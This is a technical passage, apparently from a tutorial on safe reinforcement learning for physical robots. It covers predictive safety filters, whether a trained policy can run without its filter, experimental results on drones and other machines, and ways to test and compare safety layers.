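Wabersich and colleagues seem to disagree with the theorem. They write that a guarded learner can perform worse than an unrestricted one, and call this loss "conceptually inevitable" when a guard restricts the available actions. In their car simulation, the guarded learner ended with a slightly higher average cost.

The two claims use different comparisons. Oh and colleagues compare the filtered policy with the best safe policy, while Wabersich and colleagues compare it with a policy that may break the limits. Suppose the cart is rewarded only for reaching the wall quickly. An unrestricted learner would hit the wall at full speed, and no safe policy could match its time. A perfect filter would still allow the fastest approach that stops before the wall.

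Calling the loss of return "inevitable" is still too strong for many tasks. If the best unrestricted policy is already safe, as when a drone only has to hover in the middle of its permitted region, a perfect filter does not lower the best achievable return. Some of the loss in the car simulation may also come from the guard's wide margins, which a perfect filter would not have.

### Why the theorem does not cover most predictive guards

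A guard with a short horizon lacks the second property of a perfect filter because it changes some safe actions. With H = 3, the example cart's top speed is 0.4 metres per second, so it needs about 25 seconds to cover ten metres, compared with about 10 seconds at the 1 metre per second that H = 6 allows. Training cannot recover this time. If the guard always finds a plan and leaves every action it accepts unchanged, the proof still gives the weaker result that the learner can reach the best return possible with the accepted actions. The loss in return depends on the horizon and the terminal set.

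The first property no longer holds when the safety tolerance is above zero. The theorem requires failure to have probability zero, while the safety guide allows a small chance of drawing an action from which the cart cannot stop in time. After such a draw, no filter has a safe action to return. The comparison also becomes unclear, because a policy that may take small risks can get more reward than the best policy that takes none.

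Setting ε to zero does not solve this when the disturbances are Gaussian. Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size, so no state is certain to stay safe, and the theorem applies to no starting state.

The guide also differs from the theorem's filter in that it takes a whole distribution over actions instead of a single action. A designer could treat the mean and spread as the action and repeat the argument, but the result would cover only Gaussian policies that the guide accepts, and only as long as the guide never needs slack. Restricting the policy to distributions the guide accepts need not reduce return much at the end of training. The guide leaves N(0.974, 0.01²) unchanged in the example state, so a policy that has almost stopped exploring can accelerate nearly as hard as the limit allows.

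Some guards also keep internal state from one step to the next. In the certification scheme of Wabersich and colleagues, the permitted actions depend on a simulated nominal state as well as the measured one. The same proposed action in the same measured state can therefore have different results, which violates the assumption that the state and action determine the probability distribution of the next state. Giving the policy the nominal state as an extra input fixes this.

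A guard that changes during training, for example by enlarging its terminal set or updating its model, also breaks the assumption of fixed rules. The designer can train in stages and change the guard only between them, so that the theorem's conditions on fixed rules hold within each stage. An off-policy learner that stored proposed actions should discard or recompute its old records when the guard changes, because the same proposal may now lead to a different executed action.

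## Deciding whether the guard can be removed after training

Removing the guard after training saves computing time. The quadrotor's safety guide, for example, solves an optimisation problem fifty times a second. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that the correction penalty makes removal possible, because it trains the base policy to propose only actions the guide would accept. The guard then also no longer has to keep overriding the policy near the limits. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give another reason for removal. They train a walking robot behind a guard in simulation but leave the guard off the real robot, partly because errors in estimating the robot's state from sensor data make a guard hard to use there.

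### Why an optimal policy needs no correction

Theorem 3 of Pfrommer and colleagues concerns a policy whose parameters θ maximise the penalised objective. It states that the guide leaves this policy's proposals unchanged, except in states that the policy visits with probability zero. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose θ is optimal, but the guide still corrects the policy in some of the states it visits. For example, the policy proposes N(1, 0.5²) for the cart at 0.61 metres, and the guide returns N(0.534, 0.181²).
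2. Now take a new policy that proposes the guide's output in the first place. The guide leaves these proposals alone, because they already meet the limits and no distribution is closer to them than they are to themselves.
3. The machine draws its actions from the same distributions under both policies. It therefore visits the same states and earns the same average reward.
4. The rewards cancel, so the policies' scores differ only by the penalty. The original policy pays about 0.40 whenever the cart is in this state, while the new one pays nothing.
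5. The network may be unable to represent the new policy exactly. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that it can approximate any Gaussian policy as closely as desired and that rewards are bounded, so some setting of the parameters closes more than half of the gap. That setting beats θ, which contradicts the assumption that θ was optimal.

The argument works for any positive penalty weight β and any distance that varies continuously with the state and is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal.

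The printed proof weights states by how often the unguarded policy visits them, although the objective averages over the states the guarded policy visits. This error is easy to repair, because if the guard changes no actions in the states that the guarded policy visits, both policies visit the same states.

Slack causes a more serious problem, because step 2 fails when the guide has to relax its limits. Narrowing a proposal very slightly then adds almost no divergence but reduces the penalised violation, so the guide would change even its own previous output. Every proposal in such a state incurs some penalty. The theorem therefore applies only in states where the guide finds a plan within its limits, and a Gaussian policy always has some chance, often tiny, of drawing an action that leads out of those states.

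### What the theorem leaves open

Pfrommer and colleagues say the guide can be removed if gradient ascent maximises the objective effectively, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Training rarely reaches an exact optimum, but the proof also gives a bound for imperfect training. If the policy's average score per step is η below the best possible, the average distance between its proposals and the guide's corrections is at most η/β, because switching to the corrected proposals would raise the average score by β times that distance.

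The average penalty can be small even when the policy is dangerous in some states. Suppose the policy needs no correction in 99% of the states it visits, but in the other 1% it proposes N(1, 0.5²) with the cart at 0.61 metres. Its average penalty is only 0.004 per step, which is as much reward as the quadrotor loses by hovering 0.4 units further from its target. Without the guide, half of the actions drawn in those dangerous states send the cart past the wall. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being in such a state, about 71% of 250-step episodes end in a crash.

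The size of β matters in practice, even though the theorem allows any positive value. If β is ten times larger, the bound permits only a tenth of the average correction for the same shortfall in the objective.

"Safe" in the theorem means acceptable to the guide, which permits a risk of up to ε at each planned step. For example, the guide accepts the proposal N(0.534, 0.181²) unchanged, even though a draw from it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the cart's limit. The guide can brake hard after a bad draw, but once it is removed, the policy has to brake by itself, in states it has seldom seen. A finished policy doesn't need to explore, so it can avoid this particular risk by executing the mean of the distribution instead of a random draw.

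The theorem also covers only the states the trained policy visits in the model. A gust, a worn brake or a new starting position can put the machine in other states, where the penalty did not influence what the policy learned.

### The quadrotor without its guide

Pfrommer and colleagues tested removing the guard on their simulated planar quadrotor, with ε = 0.01, H = 15 and β = 1.5. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on batches of 5,000 steps, or about 20 full episodes. A crash reduced the reward by at least 1 point, plus an amount that grew with the speed of impact or rotation, while a step spent slightly off target reduced it by a few hundredths of a point.

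The guided policy avoided violations throughout its million training steps and quickly learned to complete full 250-step episodes with the guide removed. It did not crash even though the reward favoured hovering close to the ground, which pushed it towards the height limit.

The test was easy in other ways. The simulator used the same linear equations as the guide, with no wind or other disturbance, whereas a real quadrotor's motion is nonlinear. A full episode lasted only five seconds. Episode length also measures crashes rather than violations of the guide's own limits. An episode ended when the drone tilted beyond 0.5 radians, but the guide's limit was 0.45, so an unguided drone could exceed the guide's limit repeatedly and still complete every episode.

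The results also cover only the best five of ten training runs, ranked by average performance in evaluation. Pfrommer and colleagues describe this as a common way to reduce the effect of unlucky starting parameters. It is a poor choice for a question about safety, since a policy that crashed without its guide would have scored badly and could have been among those dropped. The experiment shows that training can produce a policy that flies without the guide, but not how often this happens.

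### A harder test with the opposite conclusion

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also removed the guard in their 2024 training study, and concluded that it should stay. Their simulated Crazyflie drone, which had 12 state variables and nonlinear dynamics, had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The figure extended slightly beyond the position limits, so a drone that followed it perfectly would violate them. The guard planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second.

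The training differed from ordinary training in three ways: every action passed through the filter, the square of the filter's correction was penalised with weight α, and each episode started in a state from which the filter could find a plan.

Filtering the actions nearly eliminated violations during training, especially when combined with the safe starts. Penalising corrections made the drone's inputs smoother and could raise the return. All three changes together gave the highest return.

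The table compares policies trained with all three changes to policies trained with none. Some of the latter received a fixed penalty for each violation. Each row covers five training runs, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues evaluated from 100 starting states. The maximum return is 250. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input rate of change (m/s), with filter | Training steps in violation |
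|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No changes, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No changes, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No changes, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
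| All changes, α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All changes, α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All changes, α = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The guarded learners broke the limits in about 0.22% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for the others. The guarded learners' violations came from the slack in the filter. Part of the gap arose because episodes continued after a violation, so an unguarded drone could spend hundreds of steps outside the limits.

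In evaluation, no policy broke a limit while the filter was on, but every policy did once it was off. Heavier penalties of either kind reduced the number of violations without eliminating them.

How much the return fell without the filter depended strongly on α. At α = 0.1, it fell from 212.6 to 11.2, so the policy could barely do the task by itself. At α = 1, the weight that worked best with the filter, the return fell by 85%. At α = 10, the average held at 210.7, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50. Some flights must therefore have gone much worse, while others went better, perhaps because an unfiltered drone could follow the figure past the limits.

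A designer who plans to remove the guard should therefore choose a heavier penalty than one who plans to keep it. Raising α from 1 to 10 reduced the guarded return by only 1.6% and produced a policy that can also fly without the guard. Raising α to 100 reduced the guarded return by another 4%.

The team then flew a real Crazyflie drone twice around a flat figure of eight in 15 seconds. They trained the policies in a simulator of the drone and its software, with random changes to the dynamics and added noise. The table gives averages over five flights per method. The maximum possible return is 375, and the violations occurred during training in simulation.

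| Training | Return | Input rate of change (m/s) | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No changes, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| All changes, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| All changes, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| All changes, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Training with the guard raised the return by up to 20% over the plainest baseline, but by only 1.4% over the baseline with a violation penalty, and that baseline flew more smoothly. The guard stayed on in these flights, so they don't show whether it can be removed after training. It also protected training less well when the simulator was noisy, where even the best setting broke the limits in 2.7% of steps.

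### Why the results differ

The experiments by Pfrommer and Pizarro Bejarano conflict less than their conclusions do. Pfrommer and colleagues counted an unguided run as a success if the drone completed the episode. By a similar standard, the Crazyflie policies with α = 10 mostly succeeded too, since they kept their average return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead counted every step outside the limits. Nobody has reported that count for Pfrommer's unguided drone.

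The penalties also differ in strength. Each step of the quadrotor's task usually has only a few hundredths of a point at stake, so β = 1.5 penalizes even a small correction heavily by comparison. The Crazyflie could earn a full point per step, so α = 1 was probably a much weaker incentive, although the inputs have different units and can't be compared exactly. The Crazyflie's task also rewarded approaching and crossing the limits throughout the flight, whereas a hovering quadrotor has little reason to tilt.

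Yang and colleagues provide further evidence that the penalty is decisive. They simulated a point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Their guard uses a control barrier function, which measures how far a state is from danger and limits how fast that distance may shrink. They tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|
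| Guard and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Guard only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

With the guard in place, the penalty made almost no difference. When the guard was removed, the policy trained with the guard but no penalty did worse than one trained without a guard, as action aliasing would predict. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers the policy and filter together. A cart policy that always proposes an action of 3 near the wall could satisfy the theorem and still crash once the filter is removed.

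Even with the penalty, removing the guard raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The success rate without the guard was also indistinguishable from the 91.9% for training with the penalty alone. The guard did seem to help when training and testing included random disturbances, where the success rate was 91.7% with it and 87.6% without it.

Yang and colleagues then ran a Unitree G1 humanoid without a guard. It steered around obstacles when an operator commanded it to walk into them, and climbed stairs up to 30 centimetres high, which the robot trained without their changes could not do. They did not report how many trials they ran for these demonstrations, so the failure rate is unknown.

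In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks and evaluated them with and without their guards. They found that agents sometimes become dependent on a guard. The table shows the share of successful runs for one on-policy learner. The guard in these runs hands control to a backup controller whenever the agent proposes an action from which the backup could not recover. Each row averages ten random seeds, with 100 evaluations per agent.

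| Task | Penalty for intervention | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents never became dependent on the guard, even without a penalty, perhaps because their task of staying upright also kept them away from the limit. In the docking tasks, dependence varied between agents that differed only in their random seed. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in the two-dimensional task. An average over all seeds, or over the best half, is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular policy can operate safely without the guard.

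In all the tasks tested, agents trained without a guard and penalized for violations were among the best when run without one. A guard is mainly useful during training when violations at that stage do real damage. If training happens in a simulator and the final policy will run unguarded, the designer may not need a guard.

### A rule for deciding

The guard should stay on by default. Every study that measured violations without the guard on a task with tight limits found some, and removing it often does not increase the return. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive touchdown game, calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with that filter.

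Removing the guard is reasonable if the machine cannot run it fast enough, no version that needs less computation is good enough, and occasional violations are acceptable. The stair-climbing humanoid may meet these conditions, but a drone flying above people does not, even if its policy has never failed in simulation.

A designer who still wants to remove the guard can proceed as follows:

1. **Train for removal.** Increase the correction penalty until the return without the guard matches the return with it, in the worst runs as well as on average.
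2. **Use the mean action.** Yang and colleagues do this in deployment.
3. **Run the guard without letting it act.** Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the distance between the proposed and corrected distributions can be computed in any state. Compute it for recorded states and for states just outside the usual paths, and look at the largest values as well as the average.
4. **Test the policy that will be deployed.** Another seed may behave differently. About 300 independent unguarded episodes without a violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of episodes contain one. Showing the same for 0.1% takes about 3,000.
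5. **Repeat the process after any change.** With a guard, moving the cart's wall from 1 metre to 0.9 means changing one number. A policy that runs alone has learned the old wall and needs new training.

Failing step 3 or 4 is a reason to keep the guard and make it cheaper.

### Replacing the solver

Sometimes the designer can do the heavy computation in advance. For the cart with a speed limit, five passes of the set calculation allow a guard with H = 1. A guard that corrects single actions then only has to take the smallest of the proposed acceleration and a few upper bounds. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar step into the policy network, so that its outputs satisfy the safety constraints by construction. The method requires a valid control barrier function, and finding one for a complex machine can be as hard as computing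 the invariant set.

When the set is too complex to compute exactly, a network can approximate it. In *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) start from a filter that solves two problems at each step. The first finds the smallest possible violation of the limits, and the second finds the smallest correction that causes no greater violation. They train a network to predict the answer to the first problem from the state, so the computation time per step no longer depends on the horizon length.

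The network approximation weakens the guarantee, since the system converges to a region around the safe set whose size depends on the network's error. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports the same loss for its own approximation. It also describes a version for one or two inputs that needs no solver because it tries a grid of possible actions. Shrinking the set by the largest error is a natural precaution, provided that error can be determined.

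*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* keeps the form of the filter's optimisation problem but learns its constraints. The filter chooses a short plan y that minimises the correction, subject to

Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0,

where x is the present state. In an ordinary predictive filter, the model determines H, W and b. Here, reinforcement learning adjusts them, with rewards for avoiding violations and for leaving actions alone. (H is a matrix in this formula, not the horizon.) The filter then runs only about ten iterations of a solver. Each iteration consists of a matrix multiplication and a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so the whole filter works like a small neural network.

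In a simulated cart-and-pole task with strong noise in the proposed actions, the unfiltered system broke its limits in 85% of steps. An ordinary network trained as a filter reduced this to 9.6%, and the learned optimisation problem reduced it to zero. The learned problem needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the predictive filter, and about 120 times fewer on a system of water tanks. The comparison disadvantages the predictive filter, which used a linearised model of a nonlinear cart and made no allowance for the noise. Its solver found no solution in the noisiest tests. In one test, the filter broke the limits more often than the unfiltered system did (68% of steps against 23%), which suggests that it was poorly designed.

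The learned filter's structure allows a formal safety check after training. The check solves a second optimisation problem to find the state and proposed action that would take the system furthest outside a chosen safe set. If the system stays inside the set even in this worst case, the filter is safe from every state in the set. The check assumes linear dynamics and requires the system matrices A and B, so even a filter learned without a model needs one to be certified. It also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, which may take more than ten iterations. The filter also learns by trial and error, so it has to be trained where violations are harmless.

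Another approach designs the controller to tolerate the network's mistakes. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the approximation error as a bounded disturbance, makes the predictive controller robust to it, and then constructs a network whose error stays within the bound. The margin can greatly reduce the acceleration the controller allows. If a network that imitates the cart's guard can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared at every step, then with H = 6 the highest acceptable first acceleration from 0.61 metres falls from 1 to 0.4.

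Checking the network's plan before using it removes the need for this margin. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to propose a whole sequence of actions. A short program simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it stays within the limits, ends in the terminal set and has an objective value at most slightly higher than that of a stored backup plan. Otherwise the machine follows the backup, which is the previous plan shifted by one step. Safety then depends on the model and the backup, not on the network's accuracy.

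The check was tested on a simulated quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle and a robot arm. The networks broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the check, and in none of the 3,000 episodes per policy with it. A decision took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds, while the predictive controller's average solving times were 12 to 35 milliseconds. The machine used the network's proposal at least 97% of the time.

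Their system replaces a controller that pursues its own objective, but a guard could use the same check. Suppose the base policy outputs an acceleration of 0.8 for the cart at 0.61 metres, and a network outputs full braking afterwards. Six updates of the model show that the cart stops at 0.99 metres, so the guard allows the action. If the network instead outputs braking at 1 metre per second squared, the simulated cart passes the wall and the guard falls back on its stored plan, so the network's mistake causes an unnecessary correction but no crash.

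The safety guide could use this check without changing its answers. If a proposed distribution and a suggested plan together meet the chance constraints, the divergence is zero and no solver could lower it. The guide would need its solver only when the check failed, which should be rare for a policy trained with a strong correction penalty. That would lower the average computing load, but the processor would still have to be fast enough for the steps that need a full solution, unless the guide followed its stored plan at those steps.

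Clement and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model and measurements are exact. On a real machine, the check would need the same margins for disturbances and model error as the solver it replaces. An earlier plan would remain a valid backup only if those margins were large enough.

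## Testing a guard and comparing it with other safety layers

A useful test keeps the policy, guard, model and computer fixed throughout. It also needs one set of typical starting states, to show how often the system will fail in use, and another set near the limits, to show whether the guard works when it is needed. Pooling the two sets would hide failures in the hard episodes among the results from easy ones. In a simulator, the tester can run each starting state twice, once with the guard on and once with it off.

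### What to measure

| Measure | What to record | What a bad value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Steps outside the safe set, and episodes with at least one such step | A wrong model, or too large an ε |
| Share of actions changed | Steps where the correction exceeds the solver's tolerance | An unsafe policy, or a horizon or terminal set that is too small |
| Size of changes | The largest change to each input, and the total per episode | A policy that pushes against the limits, or chattering |
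| Slack | How often the guard uses it, and the largest amount | Disturbances beyond the margin, or too low a penalty on slack |
| Unsolved problems | Their share of all steps, and the longest run of them | A short horizon, a small terminal set, a wrong model or an unreliable solver |
| Solving time | The longest time on the machine's own computer | Too long a horizon, or too slow a solver |
| Return | The same policy with and without the guard | Low only with the guard: a strict guard, or a policy that profits from violations. Low only without it: a dependent policy |

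The percentage of steps that violate a constraint can differ greatly from the percentage of episodes that contain a violation. Twenty violating steps in 100 episodes of 250 steps are 0.08% of all steps, but they could occur in anywhere from one to twenty episodes, or 1% to 20% of all episodes.

Replaying the executed actions through the model helps show whether a crash came from a wrong model or a large ε. Suppose the cart starts at 0.61 metres, moving at 0.9 metres per second, and hits the wall after a first acceleration of 1.05 followed by full braking. The model predicts this crash, so the sampled acceleration was one of the unsafe ones that ε permits. If the first acceleration was 0.9 with the same braking, the model predicts a safe stop, so a crash would mean that the model is wrong.

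The size of a filter's corrections "measures control intervention rather than safety", as *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) says of its own results, so small corrections are not evidence of safety. Frequent corrections are not necessarily harmful either. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* notes that a policy may still produce its intended behavior when the filter changes most of its actions, as long as each change is small. The total correction over an episode also matters, so Autenrieb and colleagues evaluate their filter on the whole path.

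When the guard uses slack, the tester can solve the same problem again without slack. If this finds a plan, the penalty on slack is too low.

The worst-case solving time matters more than the average, since one late command can cause a crash. A later solve could take longer than any measured so far. *Finite-Step Algorithms* warns that its timings, measured in MATLAB, do not guarantee a worst-case time on real hardware.

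### What zero violations prove

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 4,000 episodes, the limit is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 1,300 episodes.

Pfrommer and colleagues' quadrotor trained for a million steps, or 4,000 full episodes of 250 steps, without a violation. Each episode lasts only five seconds, so even if the episodes had been independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would allow about one failure every two hours of flight.

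The episodes were not independent, because the policy changed during training and each update depended on earlier episodes. A clean run can still put an upper bound on the average risk over training, but it is weak evidence about the final policy. If the risk was zero until the last 100 episodes and 3% in each of those, the run would still have about a 5% chance of being clean. Treating the million steps as independent trials would be worse, since neighbouring steps share almost the same state.

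To measure risk, the tester has to freeze the final policy and run new episodes from independently drawn starts. Showing at 95% confidence that the risk is below 10⁻⁴ per episode takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. The tester should choose the number of episodes in advance and count every failure. With one failure in 4,000 episodes, the upper limit on the risk is about 1.2 × 10⁻³ per episode at the same confidence.

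### Measuring needless intervention

A guard that never lets the cart move would pass every test for violations. A tester should therefore report both the share of dangerous actions that the guard accepts and the share of safe actions that it rejects.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure both rates from labelled data. They simulate each proposed action, followed by a backup controller, and label the action a hazard if the backup cannot recover. For the cart, full braking can serve as the backup. At 0.61 metres, actions up to 1 are safe. A guard with H = 6 accepts all of these, while a guard with H = 5 accepts only those up to −1. Neither accepts a hazard, but if proposals are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the guard with H = 5 refuses two thirds of the safe ones.

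Their filters give each action a danger score and refuse any action that scores at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, they score known hazards that were not used in training. With 99 such hazards, setting the threshold at the lowest score keeps the probability of accepting a new hazard to at most 1%. A limit of 0.004% would take about 25,000 hazards. The bound requires the scoring rule to be fixed beforehand and the new hazards to come from the same distribution as the known ones, so it does not apply to a policy that is still learning.

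The bound holds however poor the score is, but a poor score makes the filter refuse more safe actions. This matters especially for guards that work from camera images, because the network can fail to distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues group similar cases and measure the fraction of safe cases that fall in a group containing a hazard. To accept no hazard in the data, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least this fraction of safe actions. They compared three designs in a visual navigation task. A separate network trained only on the safety labels had the lowest fraction, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

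The choice of backup affects how often a filter overrides the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that many filters check whether the backup would be safe, so they may override a policy that would have stayed safe by itself. One of the filters it reviews, gatekeeper, reduces this problem by considering several possible moments to switch to the backup.

The simplest way to check a predictive guard is probably to take a sample of its corrections and solve the same optimization problems again offline with a much longer horizon. If the solver then leaves the agent's proposed action unchanged, the correction was needless. This check reveals faults in the horizon and terminal set but not in the margins for model error, which the tester has to compare with measured errors.

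### A filter with a limit on its restrictiveness

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter with a built-in limit on needless intervention. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to and draws N random plans from there. If at least one plan is safe, the filter allows the action and stores the safest plan as a backup. If none is safe, the machine follows the last stored backup. Safety at all later steps requires that the model is exact, the plans end in an invariant set, and the filter finds a safe plan at the first step.

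The guarantee concerns the states in which the filter intervenes. Choose a share q and a small probability β, and draw at least

N = (2/q)(ln(1/β) + 1)

plans. If the filter then intervenes, one can be confident at level 1 − β that at most a share q of the plans it could have drawn were safe. (Park and colleagues write ε for q, which is unrelated to the safety tolerance.) For q = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 757.

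The reasoning is the same as for zero violations, with safe plans in place of crashes. If more than a share q of plans are safe, the chance that N independent draws include no safe plan is below (1 − q)ᴺ. By this direct calculation, 350 plans would be enough for the same guarantee.

One experiment compared two ways of sampling plans for a simulated robot among obstacles. The first fits a single Gaussian to the best plans found so far. The second, Stein variational MPC, moves 12 candidate plans towards safety while pushing them apart, so that they cover several routes. The robot got stuck and never reached its goal with the single Gaussian, but arrived safely with Stein variational MPC.

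They then tested a grid of positions at a fixed speed and heading. In each state where the filter intervened, they drew another 100,000 plans and counted the safe ones.

| q | Plans drawn | States with intervention, Stein | States with intervention, Gaussian | Highest share of safe plans, Stein | Highest share of safe plans, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
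| 0.1 | 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| 0.01 | 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 | 0.084% | 0.043% |

All the shares are well below q, as the theorem predicts. But the Gaussian filter has the lower shares even though it intervenes in over a thousand more states. It rarely draws a safe plan, so it satisfies the guarantee easily while being more restrictive. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how the filter draws its plans and is not an absolute measure. A better sampling method also helped more than a larger sample, reducing interventions by 19%, while drawing twenty times as many plans reduced them by about 4%.

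The cart shows the same weakness. After a first acceleration of +1 from 0.61 metres, the only safe plan is to brake fully for five steps, which a continuous distribution will never draw exactly. A designer can avoid this by always including full braking among the candidate plans.

A second experiment used a learned controller for cars at a simulated crossing without traffic lights and ran 100 test cases for each number of cars.

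| Cars | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Cases with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

The filter must have intervened in every case that would otherwise have ended in a collision. It therefore also intervened in 23 of the 85 cases that would have been harmless without it when there were five cars, and in 4 of 96 when there were three. The filter clearly reduced collisions, but 100 cases without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

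### Other safety layers

**A one-step safety layer** checks only the next state. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a small network to predict how each safety signal, such as a temperature, responds to the action. If the signal is now c, its limit is C and the policy proposes μ, the layer returns

a = μ − λg, with λ = max(0, (gᵀμ + c − C) / gᵀg),

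where g is the predicted effect of each input on the signal. Suppose a room is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and each unit of action adds half a degree. A proposal of 3 would bring the room to 25.5 degrees, so the layer reduces it to 2. The formula needs no solver, but it assumes that at most one limit restricts the action at a time.

In four simulated tasks with ten runs each, the layer had no violations, while penalizing violations in the reward still left many. The network had first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes could end in violations, so a real machine would need either existing logs or a backup controller to keep data collection safe.

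Dalal and colleagues assume that an action's effects are short-lived, and their layer starts correcting slightly before the real limit to allow for inertia. This is reasonable for a slow spaceship in a corridor but not for every machine. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) gives an example in which an action is safe for one step but leads to a state with no safe action. In the cart's model, the present acceleration does not affect the next position, so g is zero and the layer cannot keep the cart from hitting the wall. The layer works if its safety signals are the inequalities of an invariant set, but the designer then needs a model and must compute that set beforehand.

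**A control barrier function** limits how fast the system may approach danger. For the cart, let b be the distance between the wall and the point where the cart would stop under full braking. At 0.61 metres, b is 0.14. If b may fall by at most 20% per step, the highest acceptable acceleration is −1.3, although the cart could accelerate at 1 and still stop in time. The filter therefore brakes earlier and more gently. Schoellig and colleagues point out that such a filter needs little computation once the designer has found a valid function, because it has a single one-step constraint.

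**Reachability analysis** computes nearly the whole safe region on a grid in advance, so the filter makes few needless interventions. With 100 grid points per variable, the two-variable cart needs 10,000 points and the six-variable quadrotor needs a trillion. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes how the usual filter uses this region. The filter lets the policy act until the system reaches the edge, then applies the safest action. A digital controller has to check one step ahead, or the system may cross the edge between two steps.

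Switching to the safest action can change the proposed action far more than necessary. If the policy proposes 1.1 when the cart is at 0.61 metres, projecting to the nearest safe action gives 1, while switching gives −2. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) warns that such large changes might prevent a policy from completing its task.

**Constrained reinforcement learning** adds a limit on expected violations to the training objective but doesn't check individual actions. For example, a limit of one expected violating step per episode allows a policy that has none in 90% of episodes and ten in each of the others. The policy may also exceed the limit before training converges.

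| Layer | What it needs | What it guarantees | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step layer | Data on how actions affect the safety signals | At most the next step, if the learned model is accurate | The system responds quickly and has little inertia |
| Barrier function | A model and a valid barrier function | The system stays in the chosen safe set | The limits are fixed and the controller must be fast |
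| Reachability analysis | A model with few state variables | The system stays in nearly the largest safe set | The system is small and needless intervention is costly |
| Constrained learning | A signal that counts violations | A limit on average violations after training | Violations are harmless in training, or the limit concerns an average, such as wear |
| Predictive guard | A model, a terminal set and time to plan | A safe continuation, within the stated margins and risk | The system is too large for a grid, or the limits change during operation |

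The first three guarantees also depend on disturbances staying within whatever bounds the designer allowed for.

### A guard on a 23-tonne loader

Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) automated a Caterpillar 966 wheeled loader in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*. They used a predictive filter partly because the limits change, and a barrier function would need replacing whenever the obstacles changed. The loader bends in the middle, so both halves have to avoid obstacles. It has no sensors for its gear or hydraulic pressures, which makes an accurate model hard to write.

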